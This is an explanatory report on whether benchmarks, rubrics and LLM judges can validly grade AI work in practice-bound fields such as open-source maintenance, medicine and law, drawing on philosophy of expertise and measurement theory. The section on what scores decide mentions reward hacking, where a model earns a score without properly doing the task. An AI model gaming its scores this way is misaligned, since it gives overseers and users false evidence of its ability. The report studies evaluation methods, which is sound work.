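# Whether benchmarks and external graders can judge AI performance in practice-bound domains

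## What it means for correctness to depend on a practice

People who build or buy AI systems mostly judge them by their scores on a set of tasks, which a program, another AI model or a person grades. For some tasks, the grader can apply a simple rule. But in medicine, law, scientific research and software maintenance, practitioners decide what counts as good work, using shared standards that they have only partly written down. Researchers disagree about how well a fixed test, an automated grader or a judge from outside the field can assess such work.

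In one example from February 2026, an AI agent (a language model set up to carry out tasks on its own) proposed a change to make matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, slightly faster. According to *First Open Source Contribution*, a post from the agent's own account (crabby-rathbun, 2026), the change passed the project's automated checks. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request anyway (Willison, 2026). PC Gamer reported that he did so because the issue was open only to human contributors. The project's maintainers reserve some easy issues for new programmers to learn on, and Shambaugh told the agent that speed was one goal among many, alongside the load on reviewers, trust and the health of the community.

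That refusal had little to do with the code. In other cases the objection is to the code itself. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task from a C++ project in which the programmer has to route every warning message through one new function, LOG_WARNING. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the opening line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees exactly the same text either way. But suppose someone later changes LOG_WARNING so that warnings go to a file: the opening line would move and the rest would stay behind. The criteria for the task treat this as a "blocker", a fault that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change. (This is a criterion in a benchmark, and no maintainer turned down a live request over it.)

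*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies agents' proposals that projects did not accept, and found that 4% failed because the maintainers did not want the feature. One maintainer wrote that the change "doesn't look like it belongs in our repo". Many of the others failed for reasons such as duplicated work or broken checks. In a study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintainers would have declined a much larger share, about half, of the patches that passed their tests.

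### Practices, practitioners and outside assessors

A practice is a shared, organised activity whose members train newcomers and correct one another by common standards. Maintaining matplotlib is part of one, and clinical medicine and plasma physics are also practices. A practitioner does the work and is answerable to its standards. Shambaugh, for example, has to deal with the consequences of the contributions he accepts. A domain is practice-bound if the correctness or quality of work in it depends at least partly on the standards of a practice.

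Anyone or anything else that judges the work is an outside assessor. This includes laypeople, experts in other fields, evaluation firms and automated graders, which are programs or language models that score another system's output. A language model used this way is often called an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). An outside assessor may be highly skilled. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed 15 changes that an AI agent had written for two software projects. They knew programming well but did not maintain those projects, and they called their estimates of how long each change would take to fix rough and subjective.

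"Depends at least partly" covers two different relations. In some cases, the practice determines what is correct. Matplotlib's maintainers made the agent's change unwelcome by adopting a policy, and they might have accepted the same change under another policy. Nobody could discover that policy without consulting matplotlib. In other cases, the practice trains people to notice a fact that exists independently of it. If a doctor objects to a harmful dose, the dose would harm the patient whatever doctors believed, and an outsider could in principle discover the danger alone. Doctors learn to notice it through their practice, often by acquiring tacit knowledge, which they use and recognise but cannot fully state.

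### What a machine can settle, domain by domain

Domains differ in how much of their standard of correctness someone could check without asking a practitioner. This is separate from how difficult the work is. A program can check a proof that took ten years to find, but no program can certify some of the bedside decisions that a junior doctor makes in a minute.

A mathematical proof in a formal language is the most checkable case. A proof checker confirms that each line follows, by a permitted rule, from the axioms and earlier lines. If the checker is sound and accepts the whole proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of what mathematicians think. Mathematicians still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving and whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because a mistake in a definition can make the statement trivially true.

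A test shows how a program behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try. METR's staff reviewed one change in which an AI agent added a function for cutting text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The agent's version passed all 26 tests that the project's author had written for the function, and the reviewers judged its core functionally identical to the human version. They still would not have accepted it as written, because its tests, documentation and formatting fell short and it didn't use the project's existing helper function. They estimated that the fixes would take 15 minutes.

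The boundary between what a program can check and what needs a human reviewer can move. Reviewers once checked formatting themselves, and now a program enforces it in most large projects. FrontierCode automates another of their checks by running the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Scope, design, whether anyone wants the change, and trust in the author are harder to automate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers considered changes that had already passed the automated checks. For documentation updates, willingness to accept the change without further explanation was 85.4% when a human had written it and 66.9% when an AI had. These are stated attitudes, and reviewers may act differently in practice. The difference could be seen as prejudice or as a reasonable wish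 for an author who will answer questions next year, and test results cannot show which view is right.

Software can confirm that the dose in a clinical recommendation is within the permitted range, that two drugs have no listed interaction and that the arithmetic of a risk score is right. But doctors have to judge whether the guideline fits this patient, who may be frail, have three other illnesses and dislike hospitals. The outcome of a single case does not settle whether the recommendation was right, because good advice sometimes precedes a bad result. Similarly, a program can establish that a cited legal case exists, but Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* that lawyers have no universally accepted metric for a good contract, or for whether a summary of a case captures the right nuance.

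A machine can check only part of a research paper's merit. It can rerun the code, recompute the statistics and look for copied text. Researchers in the field have to judge whether the question matters, whether the experiment answers it and whether the result is new enough to publish, and they often disagree.

Suppose someone seeks moral advice about whether to report a colleague's drinking to their employer. A program could check little beyond what the employment contract requires and whether the advice contradicts itself. It is unclear even who counts as a practitioner. Clergy, counsellors, academic ethicists and wise friends all have some claim, but they do not train one another or answer to one standard. Anyone who builds a test of moral advice takes a side in that dispute by choosing whose answers to grade against.

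### How grading works, and where judgement gets fixed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, which people use to compare systems. The common scoring methods can all draw on practitioners, but each does so at a different stage. After that stage, the practitioners' judgement no longer changes in response to the work being graded.

Multiple-choice benchmarks fix the correct answer earliest. An expert writes a question, several options and a key, the system picks a letter, and a program counts the matches. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a lawyer's answer to the same question, which names the legal principle, applies it to the facts and then concludes. The letter in the key records only the conclusion and leaves out the reasoning. Benchmark designers accept this loss because expert time is expensive. Legal experts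 can charge upwards of $1,000 an hour, while ordinary annotators cost $15 to $30.

A reference answer preserves more of the expert's judgement. One question in the same chapter is whether an employer can fire someone for telling a coworker their salary. An expert writes a model answer, the system writes its own, and a grader decides whether the two amount to the same thing. Requiring an exact match is too strict, since a correct answer may use other words. Older formulas such as ROUGE and BLEU count overlapping words and phrases, and their scores often bear no relation to human judgement. Designers therefore began giving the question, the reference and the new answer to a language model and asking it for a score. In 2024 such judges already did better than the formulas, though they favoured longer answers and answers from their own base model. The expert's judgement therefore enters only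 when the reference is written, and the grader judges which departures from it are harmless.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from open-source projects, relies instead on executable tests. It restores a project to its state before a past repair, gives the system a description of the problem, and then runs the tests that came with the original human repair. The system scores if the tests pass. These tests reflect practitioners' judgement, but the original programmers wrote them for another purpose. OpenAI says of coding benchmarks in general that such tests validate one specific change and do not define a standard that any valid solution could meet. They can therefore be too strict, but they can also leave the correct behaviour unspecified. In another of METR's cases, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, the human version returned nothing, and neither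 the instructions nor the tests showed which was right.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader marks as met or unmet. For FrontierCode, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition, the company behind the benchmark. They chose the criteria, weighted them and decided which were blockers. Programs check the criteria that can be tested automatically. For readability and idiom, a language model scores the change against a written instruction, and the score has to reach a threshold. A change that fails any blocker gets zero, and any other gets a weighted total. Before the rubric is final, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution past it and to make it reject an unusual but valid one. The rubric therefore draws on a lot of practitioners' judgement, but the language model decides what "idiomatic" covers in each new answer, which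 the maintainer never sees. Cognition claims that maintainers would approve any change that meets the criteria, but this is the company's own assessment of its benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, carries the label "Not enough info".

In a comparison by experts, practitioners judge finished answers. An expert sees two systems' answers to the same question, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. Many such choices produce a ranking. The expert can react to a fault that nobody foresaw, but experts have to spend more time judging each new system, and a ranking of last year's models soon stops being useful. A preference also doesn't show whether either answer was good enough to act on. The same format can be used without experts, as on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by ordinary users' choices.

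### Fidelity, coverage and transfer

A grader can fail in separate ways, and evidence against one failure is often no evidence against another.

Fidelity is how closely a grader's verdicts match practitioners' verdicts on the same criterion. To measure it, researchers have both mark the same work and compute an agreement statistic, a procedure known as grader validation or meta-evaluation. The result needs a practitioner baseline beside it: how often practitioners agree with one another, or accept known good work, under the same conditions. Coverage is the share of what practitioners criticise or value that the rubric addresses at all. Transfer is how well a score predicts acceptance or results in the practice itself. (Construct validity, whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is a broader notion from measurement theory.)

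A hypothetical example shows the difference between fidelity and coverage. A hospital uses an AI system to draft the letters sent to family doctors when patients leave. The rubric has four criteria: the letter names the diagnosis, lists the medicines, gives a follow-up date and avoids jargon. An automated grader marks 100 letters, giving 400 verdicts. Hospital doctors mark the same letters on the same criteria and agree with 392 of the verdicts, so fidelity is 98%. The hospital then asks the doctors what is wrong with the letters, without limiting them to the rubric. They make 50 complaints, and only 10 concern things the criteria mention, so coverage is 20%. Their most serious complaint is that the letters don't say which medicines the hospital stopped and why, so a family doctor might restart them. The fidelity score is accurate but does not reflect this omission, because no criterion covers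 it.

Showing transfer would require a further study of whether family doctors could act on the high-scoring letters, or whether their patients came back less often. Even within the practice, accepted work can fail to produce the intended result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster, including 30 that projects had accepted. When those 30 were timed, 18 met the study's criterion for a real gain, while 9 showed no significant gain or made the software slower. A score that perfectly predicted maintainers' decisions would have rated those 9 as acceptable too.

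### What the scores decide

Scores are now used to train AI systems as well as to measure them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. METR expects models to improve most on work that a program can score, and warns that optimizing for such scores may encourage reward hacking (earning the score without doing the task properly) and bring no matching gain in productivity. METR adds that the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier if language models can judge documentation and style well enough to train on. The reliability of automated graders therefore affects what future systems will be good at, as well as how well present ones can be measured.

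Buyers also rely on scores, often ones that sellers chose. *There is no free benchmark* gives two examples from law. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool made things up in 33% of test queries, and the company responded that its internal testing found an error rate of 10%. The two tests may have used different questions, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know how the company built its own. Another firm, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on a benchmark where the task was to spot whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Models that only count words get nearly perfect scores on the same benchmark.

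The same problem has higher stakes in decisions about whether to release a system, because a benchmark is one of the few ways to predict how often the system will be wrong and whom its errors will hurt. The same article describes a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.77 among patients without a chest drain. The drain is the treatment, so these patients had not yet been treated, and a missed diagnosis could be fatal. An evaluator would need some knowledge of the ward to think of splitting the results this way, and anyone who approved the model on its overall score would have seen no sign of the weakness.

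## Philosophical arguments about judging a practice from outside

Long before anyone graded language models, philosophers and education researchers argued that only people who do certain kinds of work can judge it properly. They wrote mostly about painters, doctors and university examiners. Their arguments fit together into a case against outside assessors:

1. People can recognise some of what makes work good in a practice only by taking part in it.
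2. Practitioners judge partly by tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words.
3. A list of criteria written in advance therefore leaves out part of what an expert would respond to in a new piece of work.
4. A finite set of marked examples cannot fill the gap, because many different rules fit the same examples.
5. An outside assessor has only written criteria and marked examples to go on.

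If all five premises are true, an outside assessor cannot reliably tell good work from bad in a practice-bound domain. Alasdair MacIntyre argued for the premise about taking part, Michael Polanyi for the one about tacit knowledge, and Royce Sadler for the one about criteria. The premise about examples comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The conclusion also needs the fifth premise, which none of them argued for.

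### Whether judging requires taking part

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher MacIntyre defined a practice as a shared activity with common standards, in which people achieve goods internal to the activity by trying to meet those standards. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes this definition. His example is a clever child who has no wish to play chess. An adult offers the child candy for playing and more candy for winning. While candy is the only motive, the child has every reason to cheat. Later the child may come to care about the analysis, imagination and competition that chess calls for, and then cheating would defeat the purpose. Candy is an external good, which the child could get in other ways, while the goods found in analysis, imagination and competition are internal to chess. MacIntyre held that people can identify these internal goods only through the experience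 of playing chess or a similar game, and that people without that experience are incompetent to judge them.

Chess is an awkward example for an argument against outside graders, because chess engines rate moves more accurately than any grandmaster even though they lack the experience MacIntyre described. Someone who has never played may not know why people devote their lives to the game, but that is different from not knowing whether a move is good. MacIntyre also did not require assessors to be practitioners. When he discussed portrait painting, he said that judging it takes the competence of a painter or of someone willing to learn systematically what painters have to teach.

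Practitioners can also be wrong about their own work. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) describes the March 2016 match between Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game went against ancient Go wisdom and confused Lee, but it soon proved crucial to the program's win. In medicine, doctors bled patients with pneumonia for centuries. In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a physician in Paris, compared patients bled early with patients bled late and found much less benefit from bleeding than his colleagues believed. Louis was an insider, but people outside medicine could have followed his argument because it relied on counting. Both corrections depended on results that outsiders could understand, namely who won or who died. A contract or a historical interpretation seldom produces such a result, so outsiders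 have less evidence with which to correct practitioners.

### Learning a field by talking to its members

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space-time) since 1972. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to almost every conference and workshop they held. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their instruments, but he found he could discuss the physics with them. He called this ability interactional expertise and distinguished it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) defend the strong claim that someone fully immersed in a field's talk could be indistinguishable from a practitioner in a test that involves only language. They call this a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong. They also argue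 that peer review and grant committees could not work without interactional expertise.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes two tests of his own expertise. In the earlier one, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist from the field answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The conditions helped him because, as Collins and Evans report, the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

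The later test is more relevant to grading, because it varied the markers as well as the people answering. Nine people answered eight new questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups then marked the 72 answers, in random order, from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it). The table gives the average total for each group, out of 32.

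| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 20 | 19 |

The marks that physicists in the field gave their colleagues and the astronomers differed by eight points, and Collins's differed by ten. Social scientists with no connection to the field separated those groups by only two points, and gave the specialists and the social scientists who knew Collins's work the same mark. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other's marks were close to random. This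 evidence suggests that years of talking with specialists can prepare someone to judge answers in their field better than a degree in a neighbouring subject does. But each column of marks comes from between one and four markers, and Collins designed the test, took it and marked his own answers.

He also gave the specialists four points fewer than their peers did, and he traced part of the difference to his own ignorance. One question asked why a future detector would be underground, and Collins thought the physicists had the answer wrong. Over the previous ten years, physicists in the field had come to worry more about seismic ripples in the ground than about wind changing the density of the air near the mirrors. Collins had been going to fewer meetings and had missed the change. A stored reference answer can go out of date in the same way, and a grader using it would mark down the people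 who had kept up.

Collins noticed a second loss, which he thought harder to repair. Joseph Weber was a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, but most physicists had come to reject his claims to have detected the waves. In 1996 he published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about it and found that he was the only person who had read it. The paper looked respectable, but they ignored it because Weber had lost so much credibility. In 2015 it still passed the automatic screening at arXiv, the server where physicists post their work. Collins calls the missing skill "domain-specific discrimination". It depends on knowing who is making a claim and how far colleagues trust them.

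Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that language models lack this skill too, because people acquire it through long face-to-face contact with a community. Collins asked a panel of models to write up the supposed discovery of a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two of the models noticed that no neutron star can be much heavier than about 2.5 Suns, and none noticed that the detector could not have picked up such a heavy pair. On ordinary questions about the physics, though, two physicists gave the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mostly 7 to 9 out of ten. They sometimes disagreed, and one answer got a 6 from one physicist and a 10 from the other. Newer models may well recognise the discovery as fake. A sociologist wrote it, so an outsider with enough interactional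 expertise could expose errors that the models' fluent prose would have hidden from most readers.

Language models learn from large amounts of practitioners' writing, so they might acquire some interactional expertise. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) used the imitation game to test whether ChatGPT 5.2 could pass as a person in written Finnish. In each of 36 games, a participant questioned a hidden person and the hidden model, then tried to say which was human. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. Belonging to the community had not given them reliable criteria for recognising another member. The article also cites an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts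 right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Passing as a member in conversation is a different task from marking members' work. Researchers have tested marking by giving the same work to lay, expert and automated graders.

### What practitioners cannot write down

Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays while a radiologist discusses them. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and not the shadows the radiologist is discussing. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to make out scars and signs of disease, though no one has given the student a rule that would let an untrained person do the same. Polanyi called such trained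 perception connoisseurship and compared it to a wine-taster's skill.

He also held that people pass connoisseurship on by example, not by precept, which leaves room for a machine that learns from examples. Lyre contrasts two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on knowledge that grandmasters had stated and programmers had coded. AlphaGo began by learning from a database of millions of human players' moves, without anyone having to explain what made those moves good, and could then recommend moves much as experts would. So the premise about tacit knowledge counts against a grader that works from written criteria, but much less against one that learns from practitioners' verdicts. The difference between what the two can predict is the articulability gap, which researchers have measured on records of real decisions.

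Polanyi's student also had a radiologist who could point at a shadow, hear the student describe it wrongly and say what to look at instead. A model trained on a file of accepted and rejected work gets each verdict but usually little of that correction, so it can learn to predict the verdicts from features that happen to accompany good work, such as length or a confident tone.

Sadler studied how university teachers mark students' work. Universities often publish criteria for an assignment beforehand to be open and objective. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that breaking an overall judgement into separate criteria does not represent it adequately and can distort the grade. He identifies six anomalies in grading. For example, an essay may score well on every criterion and still strike the marker as mediocre, or the reverse.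 A marker may also notice something important that is missing from the list. In *Formative Assessment and Design of Instructional Systems* (1989), he had described some criteria as latent, meaning that they stay in the background until a particular piece of work makes them relevant. For example, few people would think to list "quotes only real people" as a criterion for a history essay until they had read one that quoted an invented person.

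To study how markers use such lists, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two universities to think aloud while grading two written assignments. The lecturers judged each piece as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria at all, and those who did mostly used them to refine, check or justify a grade they had already reached. This supports Sadler's description of how experts judge, but it does not show that the lecturers' overall judgements were better than grades built up from the criteria. Lecturers who mark by overall impression may also disagree with one another more than lecturers who follow a list.

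These lecturers were practitioners, so their difficulty came from fixing the criteria before seeing the work, not from being outside the practice. A maintainer who writes a rubric for FrontierCode and leaves a language model to apply it faces the same difficulty, while an outside assessor who can take an unusual case back to a maintainer faces less of it. Sadler also argues in his earlier article that students can develop evaluative expertise if teachers give them direct experience of evaluating, which implies that outsiders can learn to do it. On his argument, then, any rubric written in advance will have a gap in coverage, whoever applies it. The size of that gap will differ between domains and has to be measured.

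### How many rules fit the same examples

The premise about examples matters most for benchmarks, because a benchmark is a finite set of examples. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to continue a series by adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the teacher tests him on numbers below 1,000. When he goes past 1,000, he writes 1,004, then 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote before fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1,000 and four after that", so the teacher could not have distinguished the two rules using those examples.

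Kripke turned this into a more radical puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. Every sum she had done before fits both operations, so her past use cannot show which one she meant. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but argues that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

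Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models. A model's training data are a finite history of use, like the sums in Kripke's example, and a benchmark adds a finite number of cases. Correct answers to all of them fit many rules, including rules that go wrong on the next case. In the paper's addition experiment, models were almost perfect on sums of the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six published remedies often extended the range of lengths the models could handle but did not remove the collapse.

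The paper proposes tests of two abilities: turning a particular problem into a general function, and repeating a fixed procedure to greater depth. To test the first, it uses 214 school mathematics problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and quantities. The model has to write the general function and then apply it to the new numbers. Such tests rule out many shortcuts that an ordinary score would miss. But they are also finite, so a determined sceptic could raise the same objection to them that the paper raises to some earlier tests, which is that they show only "another finite extension of uses".

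One reply to Kripke is that a person may mean plus because she is disposed to give the sum for any pair of numbers, including pairs no one has asked her about. A trained model likewise gives a probability to every possible next word for any text it can take in. Barman and colleagues answer that this leaves open how anyone knows the disposition is to add and not to "quadd." Their argument does rule out certainty, but a tester does not need certainty about every number. If she suspects that a model goes wrong above 57, she can ask it for 68 plus 57, and a correct answer rules out an error for that pair. Each new question eliminates some rival rules, although no finite number eliminates all of them.

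Kripke's own answer was that a use is correct if it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues see an important difference between people and models, because other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They add that the community settles which answer is correct but does not explain what ability produced it.

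Logically, the argument applies equally to human examinations. A trainee doctor who answers 200 questions correctly may be following a rule that fails on the 201st. Examiners have two good reasons to accept the result anyway. The first is their long experience with human candidates. A child who can add three-digit numbers on paper can usually learn to add six-digit numbers in the same way, and teachers know which mistakes tend to go together. The addition experiment suggests that models can fail where this experience would not lead anyone to look. The second reason is that an examination is one of several checks. Newly qualified doctors work under supervision, colleagues correct them, patients complain and a regulator can take away their licence.

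A hospital could build some of those later checks around an AI system, for example by having doctors review a sample of its letters every week. Learning how a new model's mistakes cluster takes longer, and replacing the model may make part of that knowledge obsolete. The rule-following argument therefore leaves tests some value, but it shows that a score needs support from evidence about what the system does outside the tested cases.

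In practice-bound domains, the rival rules are usually much more ordinary than quus. Suppose a benchmark for medical advice contains many adults with a fever of 38°C and no other symptoms, and the accepted answer is that they can wait until morning. A system could learn the rule "this fever can wait" and get every case right. But a baby under three months with the same fever needs urgent assessment, and if the benchmark contains no babies, its score cannot show whether a system knows this. A doctor who treats children would think to include one, so practitioners may have to choose the questions even when an outsider can mark the answers.

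### What a novice can go on

Outsiders often have evidence beyond written criteria and examples. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, how people who can assess expertise rate the two, what interests and biases the two may have, and their track records.

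A novice can learn little about an AI system's expertise from its arguments. Goldman accepted that a novice often cannot check an expert's technical premises, but thought she might notice which expert answers objections and which avoids them. But a language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, whichever side it is defending. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to his credibility if they would repeat whatever he said. Models from different companies train on overlapping text, and some train on one another's output, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

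Ratings by qualified assessors include degrees and professional licences. For AI systems, benchmark scores often replace these, but a buyer cannot use those scores to show that the benchmarks are valid. A blind review by practitioners would be better evidence. Outsiders can more easily investigate interests, such as who sells a system, who paid for the test and whether the seller chose the test, as Paxton AI did.

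Track record is the most useful item on the list. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can check the prediction by looking at the sky on the day. An AI system can build up a record faster than a person can, because a tester can give it thousands of old cases and compare its advice with what happened. The tester has to make sure that the outcomes were not in the system's training data. The record also applies only to the version tested, which the company may replace within months.

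A track record requires results that an outsider can read, like the eclipse. In software, someone who cannot read code can count how many of an agent's changes a project accepted and how many it later removed. Counting acceptances relies on the maintainers' judgement, which is sensible if they judge well. She can also time the software before and after a change meant to speed it up, which doesn't depend on their opinion. Hospital readmissions and court rulings on legal filings can serve in similar ways, though many other things affect them. There may never be a comparable result for advice about whether to report a colleague's drinking, because the adviser will not learn what would have happened otherwise and people may disagree about whether the outcome was good.

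The premise that outsiders have only criteria and examples is therefore false in domains where work leads to public results. It is closer to true in other domains, where an outside assessor has to rely on practitioners' judgement by learning from them, training on their decisions or asking them about difficult cases.

### Good work and answerability

People who object to judging AI systems by benchmarks often conflate the claim that outsiders cannot tell good work from bad with the claim that a system that produces good work is still not a participant answerable to the practice. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a machine might draft excellent contracts that only lawyers could recognise as excellent. Even if anyone could see that the contracts were excellent, the machine might still be unable to lose a licence over them.

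In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO (the American gravitational-wave observatory), about whether its scientists understood interference well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same optical arrangement planned for the large detectors. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could add technical noise, though he did not think it fundamental. Collins's question was a good one, but in a passage that Collins and Evans quote, he wrote that "nothing turns on what I think" and that Barish was the one who had to take responsibility for the decision.

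Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the second claim in its most general form. Fenoglio argues that people who use a language model decide whether its output is correct and answer for it, and that the output's standing depends on what they do with it. Making a commitment, on this view, means holding a position among people who can challenge you, sanction you and make you bear the consequences. Fenoglio calls this criterion "positional" and says that no behaviour could satisfy it, however capable the model, so no benchmark could detect it. The paper leaves open whether some future institution could give an artificial system such a position. Because the claim holds whatever the model produces, nobody can use it to predict whether the next answer will be good. A hospital could accept the claim and still want to know which of two systems writes better letters.

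Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that humans and models reach similar answers in different ways. They divide judgement into seven stages, including perception, memory, causal reasoning and checking one's own errors, and find that humans and models differ at each. For example, a person who hears "say that again and see what happens" also hears the tone of voice, while a model that reads a transcript may miss the threat. Testers can check the part of this argument about errors, because if a different process produces bad answers, a suitable test will find some of them. They concede that newer models have become better at recognising sarcasm, but describe the improvement as fragile. If no test found a difference in the answers, the difference in process would still matter to someone who cares how people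 form beliefs, but it would give a buyer no reason to prefer the human's answer.

The two claims are harder to separate in an example from historical research. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) imagines a report with real citations, correct facts and a sound structure. But its main causal claim repeats another scholar's conclusion without working through the evidence against it or explaining why it applies to the present question. An automated grader that checked only facts, citations and structure would pass the report. A historian could add criteria for the faults that are visible in the text. But Jing also asks for things outside the text: a record of how counterexamples changed the argument, and someone who will give reasons and withdraw the conclusion if it fails.

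Jing describes a common mistake, "standing substitution", in which someone treats a genuine pass on a limited test as proof of something larger, such as an established interpretation or a general ability to do research, without adding the evidence that the larger claim needs. The test may still have been valid. A high score on discharge letters could support letting a system draft them for a doctor to check, but it would not show that the system should sign them, because the family doctor relies on the signature to know whom to call if something is wrong. The hospital has to decide who will answer that call, however accurate the grader is.

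In some practices, what members take a work to be depends partly on where it came from. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers should disclose how they used AI because recognition within a community of inquiry partly constitutes philosophy as a practice. Blind review hides this information, so it works well for comparing two written arguments but poorly for finding out whether philosophers would accept one of them as a contribution from its author. A test can fairly measure either the quality of the argument or its acceptance as a contribution, provided that whoever reports the score states which one was measured.

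Other goods come from doing the work. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a case conference, where junior clinicians learn how their seniors handle uncertainty. An AI system might produce the same treatment plan without the meeting, and a grader who saw only the plan would rate it just as highly. Matplotlib's maintainers had a similar reason for keeping some easy issues for new programmers. If an agent fixes one of those issues correctly, beginners have one fewer to learn from. Scoring the code could not reveal that loss, even if the maintainers scored it themselves.

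## What measurement theory requires of a benchmark and its grader

Psychologists have long warned, as Jing does, against treating a pass on a limited test as proof of something larger. They want to measure attributes such as depression and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, so they have had to work out what they can conclude from a test score. Researchers who study AI benchmarks now borrow their methods.

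### From a test score to a claim

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute without an agreed physical measure. Depression is a construct because no instrument measures it the way a thermometer measures temperature. Psychologists could already check a test by comparing its scores with an outside result, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis (criterion validity), or by checking that its questions covered the whole subject (content validity).

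A test can predict a diagnosis well even if it doesn't cover all the diagnostic criteria. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. A 1982 analysis found that it captured six of the nine diagnostic criteria then in use, partly covered sleep and eating, and left out agitation. Its scores could still have predicted diagnoses well.

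Cronbach and Meehl argued that when no single outcome defines an attribute, evidence that a test measures it has to come from a pattern of results. Scores on a depression test should rise and fall with other measures of depression (convergent validity) but not with measures of unrelated things, such as reading speed (discriminant validity). In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that all these checks serve the single purpose of supporting an interpretation of the scores and their uses. On his view, nobody can judge whether a benchmark is valid until someone states what they want to conclude from it.

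Michael Kane turned this into a working method. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he asks people who rely on a test to write out every inference between the answers and the eventual decision, and then to look for evidence for each one:

1. Scoring leads from an answer to a score.
2. Generalisation leads from the score on these questions to the likely score on other questions of the same kind.
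3. Extrapolation leads from performance on such questions to ability outside the test.
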